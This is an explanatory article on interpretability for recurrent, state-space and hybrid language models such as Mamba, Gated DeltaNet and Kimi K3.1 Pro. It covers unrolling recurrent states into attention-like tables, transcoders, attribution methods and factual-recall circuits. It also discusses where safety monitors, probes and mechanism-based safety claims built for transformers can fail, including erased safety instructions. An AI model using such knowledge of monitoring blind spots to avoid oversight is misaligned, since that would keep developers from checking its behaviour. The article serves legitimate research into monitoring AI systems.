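# Monitoring safety-relevant computation in recurrent, state-space and hybrid AI models

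## What do circuit methods analyse, and which models work differently?

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude write text one small piece at a time. Their developers design the training process, but nobody writes down the procedure the finished model uses to pick each piece. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure by examining a model's internal numbers as it runs. Their work particularly interests AI safety researchers because testing a model's outputs can show that it has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this problem among the reasons to examine a model's internals, along with intentions that do not show in the outputs.

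Researchers developed many of the field's tools on a single design, the transformer, whose distinctive part is the attention head. Several of the leading models with publicly downloadable weights now use recurrent layers for most of what attention heads do in a transformer. These layers carry a fixed-size memory through the text. A monitor or safety argument built for transformers may not apply to these newer models.

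### Inside a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If r is the residual stream at one token position and l counts the layers, a transformer layer does this:

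rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus every layer's contribution, apart from some rescaling that Barez and colleagues leave out of their notation. This makes it easy for a researcher to test one contribution by running the model again without it and seeing how the answer changes. The write site is the point where a researcher can read a layer's new output before it joins the sum.

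The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token position separately, and attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains many heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head scores how well the current token's query matches the key of each token up to that point, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. For a text of T tokens, the weights form a T-by-T table, with a row for each token receiving information and a column for each token supplying it. Anyone with access to the model can inspect this table, which is much of why researchers find attention heads appealing to study.

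Attention needs a lot of computation and memory because of this table. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, and a model generating text must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory.

### How a circuit analysis proceeds

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that researchers believe carries out one identifiable computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare finding circuits to reverse engineering an engine, which involves taking it apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

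Given the text "Mrs Okafor opened the door. Then Mrs", a good model predicts "Okafor" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. It can do this in two steps. First, an attention head in an early layer attends to the previous token at every position, so the residual stream at "Okafor" contains the information that the previous token was "Mrs". Then, at the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches this information, puts most of its attention weight on "Okafor", and copies the name forward as the prediction.

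An analyst who did not know this would first choose the behaviour and a way to measure it, such as the probability of the correct name across a few hundred texts with repeats. The analyst would then intervene on the model. Ablation means removing a component or direction from the running model to see the effect. If the probability falls sharply when the analyst removes one head, but not when they remove most others, that head is a candidate. Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run into another to test what it controls. Here the analyst could run the model on a second text that opens with "Dr Okafor", so that the later "Mrs" has nothing to match, and copy in the early head's output at "Okafor" from the first run. If the model now predicts "Okafor" again, that output carried the missing information.

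The analyst then draws the graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit for one of the model's general abilities usually counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on the chosen set of texts. Newer methods draw a separate graph for each input, with learned features as nodes instead of whole heads and layers.

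These methods have known weaknesses even on transformers. A circuit can describe a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas many safety-relevant behaviours unfold over thousands of tokens. Other components sometimes compensate when an analyst removes one, so a weak effect from ablation does not prove that the removed component was inactive. Sharkey and colleagues add that a single attention head can mix several unrelated roles, and that attention patterns are often misleading when read as explanations. Analysts of a model without an attention table therefore lose a useful source of hypotheses, but the table would not have given them a reliable record of the model's reasoning.

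### Tools that start from a vector

Some other common tools, such as probes, do not start from a circuit. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it does not determine the threshold at which a monitor should raise an alarm or show that the model uses the information the probe found.

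In steering, the researcher instead adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model decline harmless requests, that direction has some causal influence on refusals. Barez and colleagues warn that a model could encode refusal across many layers and components, and that finding one effective direction does not identify them all.

A sparse autoencoder tackles a different difficulty. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one can confuse. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret more easily than neurons. Training minimises two quantities together, the error in rebuilding the original vector and a penalty on the total strength of the active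 features:

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

The constant λ sets how strongly training favours few active features over an exact copy. A transcoder uses the same idea to imitate a computation. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output by way of sparse features, so that an analyst can put these features into a circuit graph in place of the MLP itself.

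Probes, steering directions and sparse autoencoders operate on vectors, and their definitions don't depend on attention. Recurrent layers also produce vectors, but they have a recurrent state that standard transformers lack.

### What a recurrent layer remembers

A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size state once per token instead of keeping a growing store of earlier tokens. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes the trade-off between efficiency and effectiveness as one of compression. Attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the context at all. A recurrent model is efficient because its state is finite, but its effectiveness is limited by how well that state captures the relevant context.

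Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent model with this update and readout:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, hₜ is the recurrent state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ determines how much of the old state carries over, Bₜ how the new input enters, and Cₜ what the layer reads out. Practical models usually restrict Aₜ to a diagonal matrix for speed, so each number in the state fades at its own rate and does not mix directly with the others. *Motif-Mamba* (2026) tries to loosen this restriction.

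Earlier state-space models applied identical coefficients at every token. Gu and Dao used a small artificial task to show the cost. In selective copying, a model must remember certain tokens scattered at irregular intervals among filler. A fixed rule treats both kinds alike and struggles. The remedy, which they call selection, is to compute B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. With a positive, fixed A, a simplified version of the update reads:

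hₜ = exp(−Δₜ A) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

The step size Δ controls how much of the old state the model keeps and how much the new token contributes. If A is 1, a Δ of 0.1 keeps about 90 percent of the old state and adds only a little of the new token. A Δ of 3 nearly resets the memory, since only about 5 percent of the old state survives and the new token dominates.

A second family of recurrent layers, linear attention, keeps the queries, keys and values of attention heads but stores their associations in a table S of fixed size. In the simplest version the layer adds one association per token and later looks it up with a query:

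Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, with output oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The update never removes anything from this table, so if a document gives a password as "blue" and later changes it to "green", a query for the password returns both values added together. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, uses nearly the same update, but first multiplies the whole table by a decay factor αₜ between 0 and 1. A factor of one half halves the strength of "blue", along with everything else in the table, including facts that the document never revised.

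The delta rule edits more narrowly. Before writing, a DeltaNet layer looks up what the table currently returns for the incoming key and subtracts some or all of it:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

With a key of length one and β at 1, "green" replaces "blue", and associations under unrelated keys stay as they were. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combined this correction with decay by also multiplying the surviving memory by αₜ. The resulting layer, Gated DeltaNet, can clear the table quickly when the subject changes, or keep α close to 1 and correct a single entry. Kimi Delta Attention, introduced in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), gives each row of the table its own decay rate. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) note that β still controls both how much a layer erases and how much it writes, and they give each operation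 a separate gate.

These choices determine what a model can recall. Yang and colleagues trained purely recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could find items hidden in long texts. In the easiest test, with 8,000 tokens of text, DeltaNet found a passkey 98.8 percent of the time and Mamba-2 only 30.4 percent. When the item was a number in a text of 4,000 tokens, the order reversed, with DeltaNet at 18.6 percent and Mamba-2 at 56.2 percent. Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8 and 92.2 percent on these two tests. But when the item was a long random identifier, even Gated DeltaNet found it only 27.6 percent of the time at 4,000 tokens. The models were small and had no attention layers, so the scores do not carry over to large hybrids. They do show that two recurrent layers of equal size can lose different information from the same text, and a monitor that reads the state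 cannot recover information the layer has already erased.

Once the coefficients are computed for a given text, all these updates are linear in the old state, so researchers can unroll them into something like an attention table.

The word "recurrent" also has a second meaning. The layers above update a memory once for each token and carry it forward through the text. A model with recurrent depth, or looping, instead gives each token more processing by running the same block of layers several times before it produces each output token. That block may consist entirely of ordinary attention and MLP layers. A model can have either kind of recurrence, both or neither. *Does the Mixer Matter* (2026), which compares tiny bilingual models, treats recurrent mixing and looped transformers as separate designs. It cites a finding that loops help relative to a transformer with the same number of parameters,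 but close only about 34 to 50 percent of the gap to an unlooped model that uses as much computation.

### Current models with mostly recurrent layers

Hybrid models interleave recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. A prominent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24 use sparse attention, in which a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. In its predecessor, K3, those 24 layers attended to the full preceding text. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, they were every fourth layer up to the 92nd, plus the 93rd, so the last two layers of K3 both used attention.

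The word "attention" can confuse newcomers because it is also used for some recurrent layers. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists all 93 layers under "Attention-Layer Composition", but the layers called Kimi Delta Attention are recurrent by the definitions above. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in such a layer keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers, with a separate forgetting rate for every row. The table stays that size however long the text grows, which saves a lot of memory. SGLang, a project that makes software for running such models, estimates that a request of one million tokens would need about 105 gigabytes on one graphics processor if all of K3's layers used the model's compressed form of attention. The recurrent state takes about 54 megabytes per request on each processor.

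K3's residual path also differs from the textbook transformer's. Raschka describes "attention residuals", connections across layers that weight earlier contributions by a learned score instead of simply adding them. An analyst would have to account for those weights before splitting the final vector into contributions from each layer, as is done on a standard transformer.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 2026, and in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* the company presents it as its most capable open-weight model. Outside rankings put it near the front. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the technology site IT Home, reported that it ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' sessions. On December 3 it led open-weight models on the Progress Index of the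 independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Other developers use similar proportions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. According to the community article *Qwen3.5* (2026), it came out in February 2026. It is no longer Alibaba's newest model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2. The counts below come from Raschka and leave out layers that do not move information between tokens.

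| Model | Type of recurrent layer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | Gated DeltaNet | 45 | 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mamba-2 | 40 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 23 | 6 |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 20 | 7 |

Ling 2.5, another large open-weight model, has an even higher proportion of recurrent layers, with seven for each attention layer. Developers keep some attention layers because these can look up a particular earlier token, whereas a recurrent layer's fixed-size state cannot store every earlier token separately. Raschka cautions that these models also differ in training data and many other components, so attributing a model's quality or speed to its mix of layers requires a matched comparison.

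The shift is not universal. MiniMax M2.5, which appeared within days of Qwen3.5, uses full attention throughout, and Barez and colleagues still describe the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The evidence for the shift comes from models with open weights, which outside researchers can inspect directly.

### Two questions for safety

A circuit diagram of K3.1 Pro drawn from its attention heads alone would omit about three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens. Analysts therefore need to know which tools transfer to such a model, which need rebuilding, and which still produce a reading that no longer means what it used to. The last group is the most awkward for monitoring, because these failures are harder to notice than outright ones. Barez and colleagues list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open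 problems.

The other question is what a safety claim should describe. Suppose a developer argues that a model will refuse to help with weapons, and cites two attention heads that detect such requests and trigger the refusal. That claim names a mechanism, so it no longer applies if the next model does this in a recurrent layer. The developer could instead give a functional description, which describes the computation by what it responds to, what it causes and how it relates to other internal states. The claim would then be that the model has some internal state that dangerous requests activate and that leads to refusal. Philosophers call the particular mechanism that performs a function in a given system the function's realizer. Multiple realizability is the thesis that different kinds of mechanisms can perform the same function.

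If the thesis holds for language models, a claim about a function could remain true after a change of architecture that would invalidate a claim about attention heads. But such a broad claim can cover two mechanisms that behave alike in every test a developer runs and still fail under different conditions. For example, an attention layer may be able to retrieve a safety instruction from half a million tokens earlier, while a recurrent layer can use only what its state still retains of that instruction.

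## Can a recurrent layer be rewritten as attention?

The recurrent layers in current hybrids can mostly be rewritten as attention. Their updates are linear once the text has fixed the coefficients, so an analyst can calculate how much each earlier token contributes to each output. This calculation is exact for the state update, but a practical layer also contains a short convolution, a gate and other operations that complicate the analysis.

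The method requires the linear rule. In older recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), the coefficients also depend on the state, so an analyst cannot separate the coefficients from the state. The difference also matters in training. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023), linear recurrent networks with multiplicative gates learned to behave like attention layers, while LSTMs did not.

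### Unrolling the state

The derivation starts from Mamba's update and readout, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ, with an empty state before the first token. Substituting each step into the next gives:

h₁ = B₁x₁

h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Each new token multiplies everything already in the state by its own A. The contribution of token s therefore picks up one factor for every token after s, and none for s itself. Reading out the state with Cₜ gives the output as a weighted sum over all tokens s up to t:

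yₜ = Σₛ w(t,s) xₛ, where w(t,s) = Cₜ (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aₛ₊₁) Bₛ

When s equals t, the product in brackets is empty and the weight is CₜBₜ. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) derived these weights in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* and showed that they form a table laid out like an attention pattern. The formula in the blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* starts the product at Aₛ, one step too early, which would make a token's contribution fade before the layer had stored it.

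In a three-token example, let A₂ = 0.9, A₃ = 0.5, and every B and C equal 1. The output at token 3 then gives token 1 a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, token 2 a weight of 0.5, and token 3 a weight of 1. If the inputs are 2, 4 and 1, the output is 0.9 + 2 + 1 = 3.9. The recurrence gives the same answer, with the state going from 2 to 5.8 to 3.9.

These weights add up to 1.95, whereas the weights in an attention head always sum to one. They can also be negative, since all three would change sign if C₃ were −1. An attention weight of 0.45 means that a token supplies 45 percent of a fixed total, but an analyst has to compare a 0.45 in an unrolled table with the other entries to interpret it.

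Another difference is that in the unrolled table, every token between s and t multiplies the weight by its A, whereas the raw attention score for two tokens depends on one query and one key. A single token with a small A can therefore reduce the weights on all earlier tokens to almost zero. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting consecutive ones, where the input 1, 1, 0, 1 should produce 1, 2, 0, 1. One Mamba channel can do this by keeping its state at each 1 and clearing it at each 0. They prove that a single attention head working on the same one-number inputs cannot do the task, even for three tokens.

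The table applies to one text only. Mamba computes A, B and C from the tokens, so changing one token can change the weights between others. The entry w(t,s) gives the direct contribution of token s with all coefficients held fixed, so it can't be used to predict the effect of deleting that token.

### How many tables a layer has

Mamba runs a separate recurrence for each channel (each entry in its internal vector), so every channel has its own table. Ali and colleagues compare a small Mamba-based vision model, which has 384 channels, with a similar transformer with three attention heads per layer. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba language model has 5,120 channels per layer, which produce far too many tables for a person to inspect.

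Mamba-2 reduces this number a lot. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, developed the theory behind it, which they call state-space duality. Each Mamba-2 head uses a single decay factor aₜ per token for its whole state, and its output is:

Y = (L ∘ QKᵀ) V, where L(t,s) = aₜ aₜ₋₁ … aₛ₊₁ for s ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The C vectors are the queries, the B vectors are the keys and the inputs are the values. The symbol ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Unlike ordinary attention, the layer has no softmax (the step that makes the weights positive and sum to one) and includes the decay table L.

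"Duality" refers to two ways of computing the same output. A program can build the whole table, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length, or carry a state forward, which takes computation proportional to the length. Dao and Gu combine the two in an algorithm that runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's, but the layer loses a little expressive power. For analysts, the main benefit is that many channels share a table. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has 80 heads per layer, each covering 64 channels.

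Researchers often average a layer's tables into one, but this can be misleading. If one channel gives a token a weight of 0.8 and another gives it −0.8, the average is zero even though both channels carry information from that token. The result also depends on whether researchers keep negative scores. When Ali and colleagues used their scores to outline objects in images, the overlap with the true outlines was 54.24 percent if they set negative scores to zero and 48.71 percent if they kept them.

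### Overwriting under the delta rule

The delta rule, which DeltaNet and its successors use, leads to a table with one further property. Write Mₜ for the matrix I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ that multiplies the old state at each token. Unrolling the update then gives:

oₜ = Σₛ w(t,s) vₛ, where w(t,s) = βₛ qₜᵀ (Mₜ Mₜ₋₁ … Mₛ₊₁) kₛ

For Gated DeltaNet, each M also includes that token's decay factor. A newer variant, Gated DeltaProduct, makes several corrections per token, so each token adds several matrices to the product. According to *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), this lets the layer rotate and rearrange its state as well as erase parts of it.

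In the earlier password example, suppose tokens 1 and 2 store "blue" and "green" under the same key k of length one, with β = 1 for both. For a query equal to k, "blue" has a weight of kᵀ(I − kkᵀ)k = 1 − 1 = 0 and "green" has a weight of 1, so the second token has completely removed the first one's contribution. If β₂ were 0.5 instead, each would have a weight of 0.5.

Softmax attention cannot overwrite in this way. Identical keys always receive identical scores, so "blue" and "green" would get equal weights. Position information can make the keys differ and let the head give the later password more weight, but "blue" keeps some positive weight and remains available to every later query.

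When keys overlap only partly, a token can get a negative weight even if the query does not match its key at all. For example, if the first key is (1, 0), the second is (0.71, 0.71), the query is (0, 1) and β is 1, the first token gets a weight of about −0.5. This is because the update at the second token subtracts part of the first token's value from the second's and stores the difference under the second key, which the query partly matches.

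A weight in such a table can be near zero because the layer never wrote the token strongly, the decay faded it, a later token erased it, or the current query doesn't match it. The cause matters if the token belongs to a safety instruction. A later query to that layer might still retrieve an instruction that the current query failed to match, but no query can retrieve one that the layer has erased. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to look at the individual factors and not just their product.

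### The fixed-size state behind the table

An unrolled table has an entry for every pair of tokens, as an attention table does, but the layer cannot set these entries independently. If we add a fourth token with A₄ = 0.8 to the earlier example, its weights on tokens 1 and 2 are 0.36 and 0.4, compared with 0.45 and 0.5 at token 3. The ratio between them is 0.9 in both cases. Because the state is a single number, a later token can only scale the weights on all earlier tokens by the same factor, so it cannot give token 1 more weight than token 2.

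If a channel's state has N numbers, the part of the table that connects later tokens to earlier ones has rank at most N. Later tokens can therefore draw on at most N independent mixtures of the earlier ones, and a larger state raises this limit. For the 128-by-128 state in each recurrent head of Kimi K3, the limit is 128 mixtures, even in a text of a million tokens, whereas softmax attention has no comparable limit.

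The running model does not store the unrolled table either. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes such a layer's memory as a short window of recent inputs plus one matrix per head, which the model never expands back into tokens. An analyst can rebuild the table by recording the coefficients as the model processes the text, but not from the final state. In the three-token example, the inputs 2, 4 and 1 leave a state of 3.9, and so do the inputs 0, 0 and 3.9. A monitor that reads only the state therefore cannot always determine which tokens produced it.

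### Do the tables identify the tokens that matter?

The first table by Ali and colleagues covers only the state update, which is one step inside a Mamba block, so it can be mathematically correct and still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Before the state update, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens just before it, and a nonlinear function called SiLU transforms the result. After the update, a gate multiplies each channel by a number that depends on the current token.

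In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) include the other steps in the table. For a given text, they write the convolution as a matrix, and the gate and SiLU as multiplications by fixed numbers. Multiplying these together produces one larger table for the block. The same approach works for other recurrent designs, including RWKV and Griffin.

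The same three researchers wrote both papers, and they tested both kinds of table by removing or adding parts of the input. If a method ranks the parts of an image correctly, hiding the most relevant ones first should quickly reduce the model's accuracy, and hiding the least relevant ones first should have little effect. For text, they used school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark, and either added the most relevant words to an empty input or removed the least relevant words from a full one. The fuller table did better on every test listed here.

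| Test | State update only (Ali and colleagues) | Convolution and gate included (Wolf and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide most relevant image parts first (lower is better) | 16.62 | 11.35 |
| Hide least relevant image parts first (higher is better) | 39.63 | 51.31 |
| Overlap with true object outline, percent (higher is better) | 54.24 | 62.51 |
| Add most relevant words first, 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.934 |
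| Remove least relevant words first, same model (lower is better) | 1.765 | 1.588 |

These scores do not test the tables alone, because they come from a version of each method that combines the tables with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. For the raw tables, the score in the first test fell from 17.27 to 13.26, so the improvement does not depend on the gradients. When Wolf and colleagues left out one component at a time, the overlap with object outlines fell from 62.51 to 50.64 percent without the convolution and to 55.78 percent without the gate, but hardly changed without SiLU.

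Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, go further and calculate the whole vector that each earlier token contributes to a block's output. Their result is approximate because SiLU does not preserve sums. It turns 1 into about 0.73 and 2 into about 1.76, so applying it separately to two pieces of size 1 gives a total of about 1.46 instead of 1.76. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, the average error per layer rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. When the researchers removed SiLU and trained the model further, the error disappeared and translation quality barely changed, with a score of 83.3 compared with 83.4. A developer could therefore build a model whose token contributions can be calculated exactly, but outside analysts have to work with the model they are given.

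To test LaTIM, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens. They expected a diagonal pattern in the table, linking each copied token to its source. On Mamba-2, LaTIM's scores matched this pattern with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the hidden-attention table. On the original Mamba, the gap was much smaller, with 0.88 for LaTIM and 0.84 for hidden attention. The test assumes that the model copies each token directly from its source, so a method that correctly showed the model copying some other way would score lower.

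Editing the table directly gives stronger evidence. *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (Chang, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) studied a later version of Mamba that learns how to weight the current token against the previous one. Resetting these weights to be equal in one early layer lowered scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 9 to 20 percentage points in each of four released models. The researchers then applied the change separately to two parts of the unrolled table. In the 443-million-parameter model, the full reset lowered the score by 18.8 points. Changing only the diagonal entries, which give each token's weight on itself, lowered it by 18.9 points, and changing only the entries for earlier tokens lowered it by 0.3. But changing the entries for earlier tokens in all layers at once lowered the four models' scores by 13 to 15 points, and testing one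 layer at a time would have missed most of that effect.

Chang and colleagues also found that similar table entries can arise in different ways. Some early heads need to keep the current token out of their output. When the token's weight was learnable, training brought it close to zero. When the researchers instead fixed the weight at one half from the start of training, the heads learned B and C vectors that were nearly perpendicular, which also brings the diagonal entry close to zero.

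### Tracing features through a Mamba block

A table shows how much information passes from one token to another, but not what it is about. In transformers, analysts can find this out with transcoders, which approximate an MLP using sparse features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested them on transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A Mamba block has no separate MLP to approximate, because it mixes tokens and processes each one in a single unit.

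The *Mambacoders* post deals with this by training a transcoder to imitate the whole block. The post defines the transcoder as taking the residual stream at one token and predicting the block's output at that token. The real output also depends on the recurrent state, which the transcoder does not receive. It can therefore reproduce information from earlier tokens only if that information can be at least partly predicted from the current token's vector.

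The post then traces features in two ways. The influence of one feature on another in a later layer is the first feature's strength times the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the second one reads. If the strength is 2 and the overlap 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. To trace a feature back to an earlier token, the post uses the unrolled table for each channel c:

contribution of token s through channel c = w_c(t,s) × x_c(s) × f_c

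x_c(s) is the channel's input at token s, and f_c is how strongly the later feature responds to that channel. The printed formula omits the projections between the residual stream and the block's wider internal vector. An exact version would have to map both x and f through these projections first.

The post treats the convolution and the gate as simple scaling. It divides each channel's value after the step by its value before, and multiplies the traced feature by this ratio. This is reasonable for the gate, as long as the analyst remembers that it holds the gate fixed and ignores why it opened. But it can credit the wrong token when applied to the convolution. Suppose a channel has the value 0.1 at the word "eat", and the preceding word adds 0.4 through the convolution. The ratio is 5, so the method attributes the full 0.5 to "eat". The post calls this "a brute approximation" that holds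 when most of the mixing between tokens happens in the state update. Wolf and colleagues saw a large drop without the convolution, which suggests that analysts should check this for each model, although that measurement came from an image model.

The demonstration used a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. The method traced a feature for food and hunger back to the word "eat". Artificially activating this feature changed the model's prediction from "excited" to "hungry", so the feature affects the output. The result shows that the approach can work, but not that the approximations would remain accurate across dozens of layers.

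### Progress on full-size hybrids

Methods that trace an answer back to words in the input already work on some hybrids. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on the original text and again with part of the text masked, then divides the difference in the response's probability among the masked tokens. Unlike a fixed table, this method accounts for keys, values and gates that all change together. In tests on the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, using 48 questions that require several facts, the 30 percent of the text that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained every supporting fact in 95.83 percent of cases, compared with 58.33 percent for an earlier method, FlashTrace. In a harder search for eight hidden items, where it could select only 10 percent of the text, DeltaTrace recovered 14.63 percent of the evidence. The method identifies influential words but not the components that processed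 them.

Circuit tracing has not advanced as far. The original method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* on an 18-layer transformer, replaces the MLPs with transcoders. As Barez and colleagues explain, it freezes the attention patterns from the original run and adds corrections for the remaining errors. Without the frozen patterns and corrections, a model running entirely on the replacements gives the same top prediction as the original on only about 50 percent of prompts. An analyst could freeze the unrolled tables of a recurrent layer in the same way, but the trace would then show only what information moved between tokens, not why the layer kept or erased it.

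Newer work on transformers has begun to trace attention as well. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which has no recurrent layers. The closest circuit work on a large hybrid is *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which extracted circuits from Qwen3.5-27B, but only within a single MLP matrix. Software for a fuller attempt is starting to appear. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module* describes an adapter that connects this interpretability library to Qwen3.5, including its Gated DeltaNet layers. But as of early December 2026, no published circuit appears to follow features through the recurrent layers of a full-size hybrid.

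## Do state-space models learn the same circuits as transformers?

Pure state-space models have no attention layers, so they give a cleaner comparison with transformers than hybrids do. Researchers have compared the two families on recalling facts, working out which person a sentence refers to, and finding something earlier in the text. Both go through similar steps, but a state-space model often performs a step in a different component or at a different token. These tasks are only a small sample of what language models do. Barez and colleagues say research on transformers has still not addressed some questions, including how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes across state updates.

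### Recalling facts

When a transformer completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in", it first collects facts about the tower at the last token of its name, mainly through MLPs in the early and middle layers. Attention heads in later layers then move the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Paris". Part of the evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), where edits to the model's weights worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers.

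Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, ran similar tests on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. They gave the model a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saved its activations. They then replaced the name with "Pelé", so that the model answered "soccer", and copied in one saved activation at a time. Each activation received a score:

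effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

Each p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.8 for Jordan, 0.1 for Pelé and 0.45 after the patch, the effect is 0.5, which means the patch restored half the difference.

On average across 400 facts, the residual stream mattered in the same two places as in a transformer. Up to layer 46, it had a strong effect only at the last token of the subject. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, and this shift was sharper than in Pythia.

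The components matched less well. The output of Mamba's state update mattered mostly at the end of the prompt, as attention does in a transformer. But no Mamba component mattered only at the subject, whereas a transformer's MLPs do. The projection that writes each block's result into the residual stream had large effects at both positions, and it was the best place to edit facts. A successful edit does not prove that the model stores the fact there, because earlier research on transformers found that the best layers to edit are not necessarily the ones that patching identifies.

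Sharma and colleagues also replaced each model's retrieval of a fact with a single linear map. The map gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations for Mamba and 11 for Pythia.

Researchers can trace how information moves between tokens in a transformer by setting individual attention weights to zero. Sharma and colleagues found this difficult in Mamba because of the convolution and the nonlinear function after it, so they blocked a token's information from reaching any later token. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues instead set single entries of the unrolled table to zero (*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, 2025). They cut the connections from chosen tokens to the final token in nine consecutive layers at a time, using 672 facts that all the models in the main comparison had answered correctly. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by",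 "Beats Music" is the subject and the rest expresses the relation.

| Tokens cut off from the final token | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Correct answer less likely, mainly in late-middle layers | Same | Same |
| Relation | Large drop in early layers, fading later | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise |
| First token of the prompt | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |
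| Final token itself | Little effect | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect |

The dependence on the subject appeared in every model at every size. Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that uses the original Mamba layer, behaved like the smaller Mamba models. Llama 3 and Mistral resembled GPT-2, so the differences are probably not specific to GPT-2.

When Endy and colleagues cut the final token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation for this. Removing information should not raise the probability that much, so the intervention probably does something else as well, such as pushing the activations outside their normal range. The same effect could partly explain the drops elsewhere in the table.

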